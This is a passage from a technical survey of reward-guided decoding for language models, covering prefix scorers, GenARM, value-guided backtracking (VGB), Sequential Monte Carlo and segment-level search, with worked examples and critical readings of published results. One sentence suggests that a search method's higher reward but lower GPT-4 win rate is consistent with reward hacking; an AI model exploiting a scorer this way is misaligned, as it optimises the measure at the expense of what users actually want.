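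Their experiments suggest that even this imperfect reference helps. When they trained without it on HH-RLHF, the average reward fell for every search method they tried, with both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B as base models. Some of the output also became repetitive, such as a scrambled egg recipe that ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

SP-PRM without its reference is nearly the same as PARGS, since both copy labels onto prefixes. This made ARGS worse in Xie and colleagues' tests, whereas it helped on two of Rashid and colleagues' three main tasks. With ARGS as the search method and the 3B base model, GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the base model's on 56% of prompts when the original outcome reward model guided the search. Training on unfiltered truncated pairs lowered this to 46%, and the full method reached 57%. The 8B model showed the same pattern, with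 53%, 48% and 55%. The reward weight may be part of the reason. Xie and colleagues kept it at 1.5 throughout, and if training on prefixes widened the spread of the scores, the same weight would steer the search more strongly.

### Regression on the base model's own completions

One can also estimate the value of a prefix from what the base model goes on to write. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, did this for attributes that a text either has or lacks, such as formality. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token v, given that the finished text will have the attribute, is proportional to

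p(v | s) · P( attribute | s + v )

The base model supplies p(v | s), and a classifier estimates the second factor, the probability that a text starting with s + v will have the attribute when finished. Multiplying p(v | s) by the true value of this probability gives the exact decoding rule for a reward that allows only texts with the attribute. Under that reward, exp(r/β) is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for all others, so its average over completions is the probability that the finished text has the attribute.

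To train the classifier, Yang and Klein turn every prefix of a text into an example and label it with the outcome of the whole text. In one test, GPT2-Medium had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. The unguided model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, though with somewhat worse grammar. (Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time.) In one couplet the line had to rhyme with "fear", and the guided model wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. A scorer that judged only the text so far would have had no basis for favoring "pretty".

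Mudgal and colleagues extend the approach to numerical rewards. The base model writes a response y, a reward model scores it, and the prefix scorer V̂ learns to predict that score from every prefix, with the loss

½ · Σₜ ( V̂(x, sₜ) − r(x, y) )²

Each prefix comes with only one completion, whose reward depends partly on chance. A squared loss suits this data because the prediction that minimises it is the average reward over the possible completions. The scorer can learn to approximate this average when there is enough data to include similar prefixes with different endings. The typical error of this method is noisy estimates caused by too little data.

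Regressing on the reward estimates the mean reward, but the exact rule uses the exponentiated average. One could regress on exp(r/β) instead, but with β = 0.1 the target is about 22,000 for a reward of 1 and only 1 for a reward of 0, so a few high-reward completions would dominate the loss. When answers are either right or wrong, it is easier to estimate the probability of a right answer and convert it into the exact value.

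Mudgal and colleagues' other variant, CD-Q, trains the scorer on its own predictions instead of on the outcomes of single completions. The target for an unfinished prefix is the scorer's average prediction one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. Only finished responses use the real reward as their target. The training responses can therefore come from any source, as long as the base model is available to supply the probabilities. However, errors in the scores of later prefixes carry over into the targets for earlier ones. In a test where the reward was response length, CD-Q predicted the length of complete responses with much less noise than the FUDGE-style version did.

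Both versions lose some accuracy. On 1,500 test pairs from HH-RLHF, the original reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the FUDGE-style scorer and 63.1% for CD-Q. These were complete responses, for which a perfect prefix scorer would match the reward model exactly. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. It may also arise partly because the prefix scorers were trained on Reddit conversations rather than HH-RLHF. The prefix scorers also inherit any mistakes in the original reward model, because they are trained with its scores as ground truth.

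The value of a prefix depends on how the base model continues it, so a scorer trained this way is tied to one base model. Rashid and colleagues conclude that each new base model requires new rollouts and a retrained scorer, which they consider a drawback of Controlled Decoding.

In practice the scorers transferred better than this suggests. Mudgal and colleagues trained CD-Q on PaLM 2-XXS, then used it without retraining to guide two larger models, PaLM 2-S for response length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. Blockwise search with CD-Q was about as good as best-of-N with the larger models. But all three models belong to one family and probably continue a given prefix in similar ways. The comparison with best-of-N also doesn't show how much retraining CD-Q on rollouts from the larger models would have helped. Yang and Klein likewise say that one can swap the base model if the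 new one splits text into the same tokens.

### Rewards from next-token probabilities

The remaining approach gets token scores from a language model trained on preferences. It starts from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution q, which Rafailov and colleagues rearrange so that the reward stands alone:

r(x, y) = β · log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

If a developer already has a model q trained to follow the preferences and the untrained model p, comparing their probabilities for a response reveals the reward behind the training. The term with Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it drops out of comparisons. Both probabilities are products over tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log-ratio for the response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

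log( q(y | x) / p(y | x) ) = Σₜ log( q(yₜ | x, sₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ | x, sₜ₋₁) )

The earlier example illustrates the sum. The first token is equally likely to be A or B. A leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal chance, and B always leads to a reward of 1. With β = 1, log Z is 1.24.

| Response | Score of first token | Score of ending | Sum | Reward minus log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2 − 1.24 |
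| A, bad ending | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 | 0 − 1.24 |
| B | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 1 − 1.24 |

Each token's score is the change it causes in the logarithm of the prefix value. Choosing A raises the value a little, and the bad ending then lowers it a lot. An outcome reward model could have put the whole reward on the last token, but here the next-token probabilities must add up to one at every step, so once the totals for all complete responses are fixed, there is only one way to divide them among the tokens. Real training doesn't fix all of these totals, because preference pairs constrain them for only a tiny share of possible responses.

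Weak-to-strong search, a 2024 method by Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues, uses these log-ratios to guide a large model with two small ones, without a separate reward model. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the original version scores chunks of text by the difference in log-probability between the tuned and untuned small models. The log-ratio measures values for the untuned model's completions, so the scores are right only if the large model continues text in a similar way.

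Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, drop the untuned model from the score. Their autoregressive reward model is a language model π whose log-probability for a response is the reward:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, sₜ₋₁)

They train it on complete preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, after multiplying the sum by a constant. During decoding, the next-token probability is proportional to

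p(v | s) · π(v | s)^(1/β)

Xu and colleagues' reward model scores every token in the vocabulary in one run, whereas ARGS has to run its reward model on each candidate token. Because training involves no base model, they can later pair the same reward model with different base models.

Leaving out the base model also changes what the token scores mean. If training succeeded perfectly and all constants were 1, π would give each complete response a probability proportional to exp(r). A token's score would then depend on the sum of exp(r) over all its possible continuations, weighted equally however unlikely the base model is to write them. In the example above, A has two possible endings and B has one, which by itself pushes π towards A. The decoder picks A about 76% of the time, compared with 61% under the exact rule.

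Xu and colleagues prove that every ordinary reward function has an equivalent of this form, and they conclude that their model can guide the base model to any distribution an ordinary reward model could reach. For any target, some π does make the decoder sample from it exactly, but the example shows that the preference loss can lead to a different π, even with unlimited data. In practice the effect is probably milder than the theory allows, because π starts as a fine-tuned language model that already gives almost no probability to nonsense. However, π may still reward a token simply for being common.

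Later work has kept this definition of the reward and focused on balancing several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM trains one reward model per objective and multiplies their probabilities, each raised to an exponent the user can adjust. *PARM* (2025) replaces these with a single reward model and adjusts some of its parameters to the user's priorities. *UniARM* (2026) also aims for a unified reward model and again defines the reward as a sum of token log-probabilities.

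### How GenARM performed

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B as the base model and GPT-4 as the judge. The baselines included CARDS, which is Li and colleagues' segment-level method, and Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 tokens and then scores the result with an outcome reward model.

| GenARM compared with | GenARM better | Tie | GenARM worse |
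|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65% | 8% | 26% |
| Transfer-Q | 66% | 6% | 28% |
| CARDS | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| DPO | 48% | 7% | 45% |

GenARM's lead over ARGS is far too large to be chance, but its three-point lead over DPO could be, since the sampling error of such a difference on 300 prompts is between five and six points. A near tie with DPO is also expected, because both methods train a copy of the same 7B model on the same preference pairs with a similar loss. For the same reason, GenARM saves no training at this size.

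The saving comes from using a small reward model to guide a large base model. Xu and colleagues trained a 7B reward model on UltraFeedback and used it to guide Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. They measured how often each system's answers beat those of the unguided 7B model. Guidance gave the 70B model more than 70% of the improvement it gained from DPO training. ARGS produced gibberish at its usual reward weight of 1.5, so they had to lower the weight to 0.4. They suspect that the outcome reward model's errors on prefixes matter more in these longer responses.

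GenARM also beat best-of-16 in direct comparison at all three sizes. When both were compared with GPT-4's answers instead, GenARM still had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher win rate after a correction for response length, and even beat the 70B model trained with DPO on that measure. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the correction, which favoured best-of-16 because its answers were much shorter than GPT-4's.

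## How small errors build up over a long response

Xu and colleagues suspected that a reward model's errors on prefixes do more harm in longer responses. Theory supports this for token-level guidance, where a long response takes hundreds of decisions, each based on a new estimate. Even small errors in these estimates can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues show how this happens in two small examples, then propose a decoding procedure that corrects earlier choices by deleting tokens.

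### What exact values save

In the first example, a response is a string of H letters, and the base model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each position. The target is the base model's distribution restricted to strings without a c. Drawing whole strings until one contains no c gives an exact sample from the target, but each string meets this condition with probability (2/3)^H, so for H = 32 it takes about 431,000 draws on average.

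The value of a prefix here is the probability that the finished string will contain no c. It is zero if the prefix contains a c, and otherwise (2/3)^n, where n is the number of letters left. To follow the exact decoding rule, the search proposes a letter from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to the value of the new prefix. It accepts every a and b and rejects every c, so it needs 1.5 proposals per letter on average, or 48 for the whole string.

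### A ten per cent bias

Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the prefix ends in a, and exact otherwise. Guided sampling then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half. For ε = 0.1 this is 52.4%, a small change at each step. The table shows how this affects the number of a's in a string.

| Length | Average number of a's, exact | Average number of a's, biased | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
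|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no possible responses. With strings of 10,000 letters, one could tell almost every biased string from an exact one by counting the a's.

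The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only with √H. Relative to that variation, the surplus is therefore proportional to ε√H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at least of order ε√H until it levels off near 1. To keep the output equally close to the target at a hundred times the length, a developer would need estimates with a tenth of the error.

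Every biased string still obeys the rule against c, so the bias is harmless if someone needs only one valid string, but not if they want the output to represent what the base model would write under the constraint.

### Values that arrive one token late

In the second example, the errors do reduce the reward. The base model writes H random bits, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/H. Each 1 then multiplies the string's target probability by about 2.7, so the exact rule picks a 1 with probability 0.73. Suppose the estimate for each prefix is the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. This estimate doesn't depend on the newest bit, so both candidates get the same score and the search picks each half the time. The average reward is 0.5, the same as without guidance, compared with 0.73 under the exact rule.

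This estimate is never off by more than a factor of 1.86. It also contains useful information about every bit, but only after the search has made a selection.

Such delays are plausible in real text because a scorer may not detect a bad sentence until it is complete. Li and colleagues found that reward models were more reliable on text cut at the end of a unit of meaning.

### Estimates whose errors cancel

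Exact intermediate values cancel over a whole response because each one equals the average of the values one token later. The biased estimate does not equal its own average one letter later. After an a, the estimate is 1.1 times the exact value, but that average is only 1.05 times the exact value. This mismatch multiplies the string's probability by 1.1/1.05, or about 1.048, for every a and by 1/1.05, or about 0.952, for every b. A string of 100 a's is therefore about 105 times as likely as it should be.

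Rohatgi and colleagues call an estimate consistent if it is the exact value function for some other reward. Decoding with a consistent estimate samples exactly from that reward's target distribution. The intermediate values cancel in each response's probability, leaving only the errors at the empty prefix and the finished response. If the estimate is always within a factor κ of the exact value, no response's probability is off by more than a factor of κ², whatever the length. For example, if the estimate is the exact value function for a reward that overrates strings ending in *a* by 10%, guided sampling picks *a* 52.4% of the time at the last position and 50% everywhere else. The total variation distance from the intended target stays at 0.024, even for 10,000 letters.

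The log-ratio between a tuned and an untuned language model, described in the previous section, gives consistent estimates by construction, while regression on the base model's completions does nothing to make estimates consistent. The value the log-ratio implies for a prefix is the tuned model's probability divided by the untuned model's. Averaged over the next token, this value stays the same because the tuned model's next-token probabilities add up to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why Zhixuan Liu and colleagues had found that such implicit values guide token choices better than values learned by regression.

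A consistent estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose the tuned model itself picks the letter a 52.4% of the time at every position. Its implicit values are consistent, but guided sampling produces exactly the same surplus of a's as before. However, κ is 1.1 for the regression estimate and about 130 for the implicit one at 100 letters. The small errors have built up inside the estimate instead of during decoding. Rohatgi and colleagues note that implicit values may be harder to learn.

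The cancellation also requires the untuned model to be the one that generates the text. GenARM leaves the base model out of its token scores, and weak-to-strong search takes its log-ratios from a different, smaller model, so neither is consistent in this sense.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), keeps the ordinary regression estimate and changes the search. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, in which each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and takes a random walk on that tree. At a prefix s, each step works as follows:

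1. Give every extension s + v the weight p(v | s) · V̂(s + v), as in ordinary token-level guidance.
2. Give the deletion of the last token the weight V̂(s). The empty prefix has nothing to delete, and a complete response allows no move except deletion.
3. With probability one half, stay at s. Otherwise pick one of the moves with probability proportional to its weight.

After a fixed number of steps, the procedure returns the current text if it is complete and otherwise starts again. The pauses in step 3 ensure that the walk settles into a stable distribution.

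With exact values, the weights of the extensions add up to V(s), so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. Errors upset this balance in a useful way. In the letter example, the overestimate that made *a* too likely also makes its deletion more likely. When the walk moves from a string ending in *a*, it deletes the *a* 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a *b*. In the example with the late values, it deletes a final zero 65% of the time and a final one 41% of the time, so the late information now improves the string.

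In the long run, the walk moves from s to s + v as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to p(s + v) · V̂(s + v). A complete response connects only to the prefix one token shorter, so the time the walk spends on it is proportional to p(y | x) · V̂(x, y). If V̂ equals exp(r/β) at complete responses, the time spent on each one is exactly proportional to its probability under the target distribution. Errors in V̂ at earlier prefixes change how much time the walk spends on unfinished text, but they don't change the proportions among complete responses.

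The procedure generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They used it to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform random samples of those solutions. The value in the letter example is such a count divided by the number of possible endings.

### What the guarantees require

The strongest theorem assumes that the estimate is within a factor κ of the exact value at every prefix and that the search can compute the final reward exactly. Under these assumptions, VGB can draw complete responses from a distribution arbitrarily close to the target, in a number of steps that grows as H²κ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. A larger κ slows the walk but does not bias its output.

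The exact final reward is available when a program can check the answer, but when the goal is human preference, a developer has only a reward model. If the developer used its score as the final reward, VGB would sample from the reward-tilted distribution for that reward model. This would remove the effect of errors on prefixes, but any complete response that the reward model scores too highly would still be too likely.

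Without an exact final reward, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result under a more realistic condition on the estimates. At each length, the ratio V̂/V and its inverse must both average at most κ over prefixes drawn from the target, which allows large errors at a few prefixes. Then, except on responses that make up a share δ of the target's probability, VGB's probability of producing a response is lower than the target's by a factor of at most 48Hκ²/δ. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 18,600 for H = 32, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1. But the factor grows only in proportion to the length H, and running best-of-N on top of VGB can compensate for this looseness if one can evaluate the reward.

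Developers usually measure error in other ways, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that three natural alternatives are too weak.

A small average error does not guarantee accurate sampling from the target if the average is taken over the base model's prefixes instead of the target's. In one counterexample, the base model writes 32 random bits, and only strings that start with 16 zeros have any probability under the target. One secret ending accounts for half of that probability, but the estimates don't reveal it, so no algorithm can use them to find it. The average error is still only about 0.0015%, because the base model hardly ever starts with 16 zeros.

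The error could also be measured as a difference, V̂ − V, instead of a ratio. If only one 32-bit string is correct, the exact values in the first half are at most 1/65,536, so an estimate of zero there is almost right by this measure, but the search has to guess the first 17 bits without help. Rohatgi and colleagues offer a partial fix for cases where the error is small compared with the value of the empty prefix. A developer who knows that value can add a small multiple of it to every estimate so that the average condition holds.

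The last alternative is the mean squared error of the logarithm of the value, multiplied by β. Huang and colleagues derived useful guarantees from a mean squared error for complete responses. For long responses built token by token, Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where this error is only of order β² under both the base model and the target. Even so, any algorithm without access to the final reward undersamples responses that make up at least a quarter of the target's probability by a factor of more than 2^(H−3), which is about 500 million for H = 32.

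An estimate with a low validation loss on the base model's text may therefore still not be good enough for VGB. The counterexamples are artificial, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training produces estimates that meet their condition.

### Experiments with VGB

The version of VGB in the experiments drops the pauses and stops at the first complete response it reaches. Stopping early can bias the output. In the letter example with a 10% error and an exact final reward, the bias is tiny. The share of a's is 51.2% at the next-to-last position, 50.8% at the one before, and closer to 50% at earlier positions.

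Rohatgi and colleagues trained small neural networks on 500 to 10,000 sampled strings to estimate values for the letter task. VGB produced output closer to the target in KL divergence than token-level guidance did, and the difference grew with string length. They tested only strings of 5 to 10 letters because estimating the divergence takes many samples of every possible string.

In the **parity task**, the delay from the second example arises from training. The base model writes blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block is 1 if the earlier ones contain an odd number of ones, and a string is correct if every block ends in 0. The last free choice in a block decides the outcome, but recognising a good choice requires computing a parity, which neural networks learn slowly. Until they learn it, token-level guidance gets each block right half the time, and all eight blocks right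 once in 256 attempts. When the last bit is wrong, VGB goes back and tries again. After the earliest training checkpoints, VGB found correct strings in less wall-clock time, and its lead grew with length. The advantage came from the period when the networks could judge finished blocks but not yet the choice before the end.

The next task uses a small transformer trained to write balanced sequences of round and square brackets, such as "[()]". Rohatgi and colleagues prompted it with 16 round brackets, an unusual opening because its training data contained mostly square brackets. They then drew 3,000 completions with each method, using trained value estimates instead of true rewards.

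| Method | Valid completions | Distinct valid completions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level guidance | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB raises the share of valid completions from 58% to 93% without losing variety. Taking the highest-valued of eight candidates at every token produces even more valid completions but few different ones, so it is the better choice for someone who wants only a valid answer. VGB also takes about 23 times as many steps as token-level guidance. A fair comparison would be to draw 23 guided completions and keep one with a high estimated value, but Rohatgi and colleagues do not report it.

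They also tested how faithfully the methods reproduce the target on 12 unusual openings, this time with the true reward at the end. They compared the positions of opening brackets in the output with those in valid completions by the base model. VGB had the smaller error on all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39 for token-level guidance. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to change direction, saved steps but raised the error to about the level of token-level guidance.

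Backtracking can help well before a response ends. For one opening, token-level guidance most often made its first fatal mistake at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17, and the average estimated value dropped soon after.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, was used to write valid Python tests for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB and token-level guidance both used the true reward at the end, so the experiment compares how well their valid tests match the target distribution. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), against 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for token-level guidance. Token-level guidance did slightly better on the types of object in the lists, but the difference was within the margin of error. The share of distinct tests was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%.

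Without the true reward, VGB produced valid tests more often than token-level guidance, but only when the value estimate used the language model's activations averaged over all the tokens so far. The advantage disappeared when Rohatgi and colleagues trained the estimate on the last token's activations alone, which they suspect mostly reflect recent tokens.

**Avoiding a letter.** The last task needs no trained estimate. The same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e, and succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. The usual method blocks any token that contains an e, which can leave the model with no sensible way to continue. One output mentions "hamburgars". For VGB, the estimated value was zero for text with an e and otherwise α to the power of the number of tokens left. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than the usual method's over a wide range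 of α. The margin grew from 8 to 16 tokens but was about the same at 32, although the theory might suggest that it would keep growing.

### Many prefixes instead of one

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, study another way to stop the errors from building up. (Rohatgi is an author of both papers.) Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N prefixes, or particles, at once. At each step it extends every prefix by one token sampled from the base model and gives the result the weight

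V̂(new prefix) / V̂(old prefix)

It then samples N prefixes from these results in proportion to their weights, which tends to duplicate promising prefixes and eliminate poor ones.

Dividing by the old value corrects earlier errors. In the letter example, a prefix that ends in "a" gets a weight 10% too high. At the next step, the method divides by the same inflated value, which removes the prefix's advantage over the others. Token-level guidance never removes this advantage, because it follows a single prefix and compares only that prefix's extensions with one another.

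When the final reward is exact, Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

H · √( C · (1 + D) / N )

C is the largest ratio between the target's probability for a next token and the base model's. D measures how much the estimate distorts the distribution over prefixes of any one length, using an average instead of the worst case. In the letter example with a 10% error, C is 1.5 and D is only 0.002 at every length, because only the last letter of the prefix is biased. The error in the values therefore hardly matters, but the bound still contains H, so N has to grow with the square of the length. For a guaranteed distance of 0.1 with 100 letters, the formula gives about 1.5 million particles, although far fewer may be enough in practice.

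Golowich and colleagues say that this strengthens the guarantees for VGB. The method also extends all its prefixes in parallel, whereas VGB must take its steps one at a time. However, it needs at least on the order of √H particles even when the values are exact, while token-level guidance needs only one prefix in that case. They fix this with a variant that accepts or rejects each extension according to its value. But they also prove that, for any method of this family that does not look ahead, the number of particles must grow with length, though very slowly, even when every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth.

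*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyses a related particle method that averages the estimated values of several sampled next tokens at each step.

To test their theory, Golowich and colleagues had a language model imitate its own behaviour under a different prompt, a task for which they could compute exact values. The sampling error of Sequential Monte Carlo rose with both C and the distortion of the values, as the theorem predicts. On most of the competition problems in MATH-500, Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles beat best-of-32. But accuracy on MATH-500 did not rise as the value estimates improved, and it was often higher when the distortion was larger.

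This is a reason not to judge estimates for mathematics by sampling theory alone. One possible explanation is that a distorted sample of correct answers still earns full marks, just as a string with too many a's is still valid.

### Limiting the effect of each score

A simpler way to contain errors is to limit how far any single score can move the search. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, replace the reward r by

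B · σ( α · (r − m) )

which always lies between 0 and B. The threshold m depends on the prompt, and α sets how sharply the new reward rises around it. They derive this from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. Here the first player chooses the reward, and the language model responds by maximising that reward minus the KL penalty. If rewards must lie between 0 and B, the best choice is to give B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The formula is a smooth version of that rule.

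Bounding alone helps when guidance is strong. Wang and colleagues ran ARGS with the open model Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts. As they raised the reward weight, the average reward rose, but the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the unguided one fell below 40%. Capping each score at 2 or 5 lowered the average reward but raised that share.

A separate test added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores that steer ARGS, then measured the output using the same reward model without the noise. SHP is a set of questions and answers from Reddit.

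| Average reward | ARGS | ARGS with noise | Shaped reward | Shaped reward with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.33 | 3.31 |
| SHP | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.40 |

On HH-RLHF with noise, decoding with the shaped reward scored 3.31, compared with 3.14 for ordinary ARGS. More than half of that gap existed without noise. On SHP, noise slightly raised the reward of ordinary ARGS, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance. These figures only weakly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that shaping makes decoding robust to noise.

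Random noise in a reward model builds up less over a long response than a consistent bias does. Noise favours different candidates at different tokens, so its effects on the average reward partly cancel. A reward model that always slightly overrates the same kind of token, like the estimate that favoured the letter "a", pushes every choice towards that kind of token.

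## Scoring by token, by segment or by whole response

Token-level guidance can redirect a response as soon as it goes wrong, but it makes many decisions using scores based on less text. Best-of-N chooses once, among finished responses, so it can't correct one that goes wrong early. Segment-level search falls between the two. The best choice depends on how accurate the scores of unfinished text are and how many candidates the compute budget allows.

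A simple example shows both effects. Suppose a response has four blocks, the base model writes each block well half the time, and a response is good only if all four blocks are. A complete sample is good with probability 1/16. Best-of-N draws N complete samples and chooses among them with a perfect reward model. Blockwise search writes N candidates for each block in turn, so it generates the same amount of text. At some blocks, however, its scores are useless and it picks at random.

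| N | Best-of-N finds a good response | Blockwise search with perfect scores | Share of blocks with useless scores at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 77% | 56% |
| 16 | 64% | almost 100% | 21% |
| 64 | 98% | almost 100% | 0.8% |

With four candidates, blockwise search does better than best-of-N even if its scores are useless at half the blocks. With 64, best-of-N hardly ever fails, so blockwise search needs useful scores at more than 99% of blocks to match it. Real reward models also err on complete responses, and a larger N magnifies those errors, so best-of-64 has less of an advantage in practice.

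### Three granularities with the same amount of text

Xie and colleagues varied the search method and the scorer on HH-RLHF. The scorer was either an ordinary outcome reward model built on Gemma 2B or the same model after SP-PRM training on truncated pairs. GPT-4 compared each guided response with an unguided one from the same base model.

Chunk-level beam search keeps eight prefixes, writes eight 30-token continuations of each, and keeps the best eight of the 64 results. Token-level beam search does the same with single-token continuations. Both generate about 64 tokens for every token of the final response, as best-of-64 does, but they differ in how often the scorer discards candidates. ARGS instead scores the 30 most probable next tokens at each step.

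| Guided response at least as good as the unguided one | 3B, original scorer | 3B, SP-PRM | 8B, original scorer | 8B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.3% | 57.0% | 52.7% | 55.3% |
| Token-level beam search | 61.7% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 68.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| CARDS | 62.3% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 69.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 71.7% | 77.7% | 70.3% | 75.0% |

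The base models are Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the amount of generated text was the same, coarser scoring did better with both models and both scorers. All the percentages are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test set of 300 prompts. The standard error of a difference would then be almost four points, so the ten-point gap between token-level beam search and best-of-64 is probably real, but the gap between chunks and whole responses could be due to chance. Best-of-16 matched chunk-level search with the original scorer while generating a quarter as much text.

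SP-PRM raised the win-or-tie rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gain was only 0.6 to 2.7 points for ARGS and token-level beam search, which rely most on prefix scores, but about five or six points for best-of-64, which never scores a prefix. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better scoring overall rather than better scoring of prefixes, perhaps learned from the 7B reward model that filtered the training pairs. When Xie and colleagues trained on truncated pairs without this filter, the win-or-tie rates for best-of-64 fell to 67.0% and 66.0%, below those of the original scorer.

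The order was the same on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With Llama 3.2 3B and the original scorer, attacks succeeded 48.6% of the time without search, 40.1% with token-level beam search, 35.6% with chunk-level search and 34.2% with best-of-64. On the GSM8K word problems, best-of-16 solved 63.5% with the 1B model and 70.5% with the 3B model, compared with 57.5% and 65.5% for chunk-level search. However, best-of-8 solved only 50.5% with the 1B model, less than the 54% that model solved without search. The 13-point gain from going from 8 to 16 samples is hard to explain, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

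On TL;DR summaries, chunk-level search beat best-of-64 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. But for all twelve combinations of search method and scorer, the 3B model's score is exactly 0.0504 higher than the 1B model's. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount every time, so the ROUGE-L results are not usable evidence until someone explains the pattern.

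### When reward and win rate disagree

With the 3B model, switching best-of-64 to SP-PRM lowered the average reward from 3.26 to 3.04 but raised the win-or-tie rate from 71.7% to 77.7%. Xie and colleagues measure average reward with the response-level reward model used in decoding, so it is unclear which model scored the SP-PRM outputs.

If the original reward model computed both averages, the fall isn't evidence against SP-PRM, because best-of-N with the original model already picks the candidate that model scores highest, and no other scorer could get a higher average from the same candidates. If SP-PRM scored its own outputs, the two averages are on different scales. Either way, average reward can't show which scorer chooses better in best-of-N, and GPT-4's evaluation is more informative.

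Rewards are easier to compare between search methods that use the same original scorer. With the 8B model, chunk-level search earned a higher average reward than best-of-64 (3.67 against 3.50) but a lower win-or-tie rate (66.0% against 70.3%). This is consistent with reward hacking, since selecting more often gives the search more chances to exploit the scorer, but the difference in win-or-tie rate is too small to confirm it.

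### Cutting the text where the model is uncertain

Chunks of fixed length often end in the middle of a phrase. CARDS, the method of Li and colleagues, chooses better places to cut, so that an ordinary outcome reward model can score the result. It relies on the observation that a language model is usually confident within a unit of meaning and less certain about how the next one begins. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

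H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. An entropy of 3, the threshold Li and colleagues used for LLaMA-7B, corresponds to a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens. For Mistral 7B they used 2, which corresponds to about seven. The method builds a response in three repeated steps:

1. The base model writes until the entropy of the next token reaches the threshold, or until the segment reaches a length limit such as 32 tokens.
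2. The reward model scores the prompt, the text accepted so far and the new segment together.
3. If the score r reaches a target τ, the search accepts the segment. Otherwise it accepts with probability exp((r − τ)/β), and if it rejects the segment, the base model writes another.

With β = 0.7, the value used in the experiments, a segment that scores one point below the target has a 24% chance of acceptance. The target rises with the length of the text, as prefix scores tend to.

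On HH-RLHF, the outcome reward model was nearly as accurate on text cut this way as on complete responses. It was also more accurate than two earlier methods, one in which the language model evaluates its own text and one that derives rewards from the probabilities of a preference-tuned model. Li and colleagues conclude that where the text is cut matters more than how it is scored. But the comparisons with the earlier methods change both the cut and the scorer, so they can't separate the two effects.

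A more useful test here used a single reward model. With Mistral 7B, ending each segment at a full stop gave a GPT-4 score of 7.80 out of 10, compared with 7.66 for cutting at points of high entropy. It also took 55% more runs of the base model, because sentences are longer than the usual segments and rejecting one wastes more text. High entropy is therefore a reasonable way to choose cuts with fewer model runs, though full stops seem to give responses that are at least as good.

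Badly placed cuts do some harm. Li and colleagues processed several prompts in parallel by cutting all the responses in a batch at the same point, according to their average entropy. The reward fell from 12.17 for single prompts to 9.74 for batches of four, and the GPT-4 score fell from 7.66 to 7.48.

They also timed the methods on HH-RLHF:

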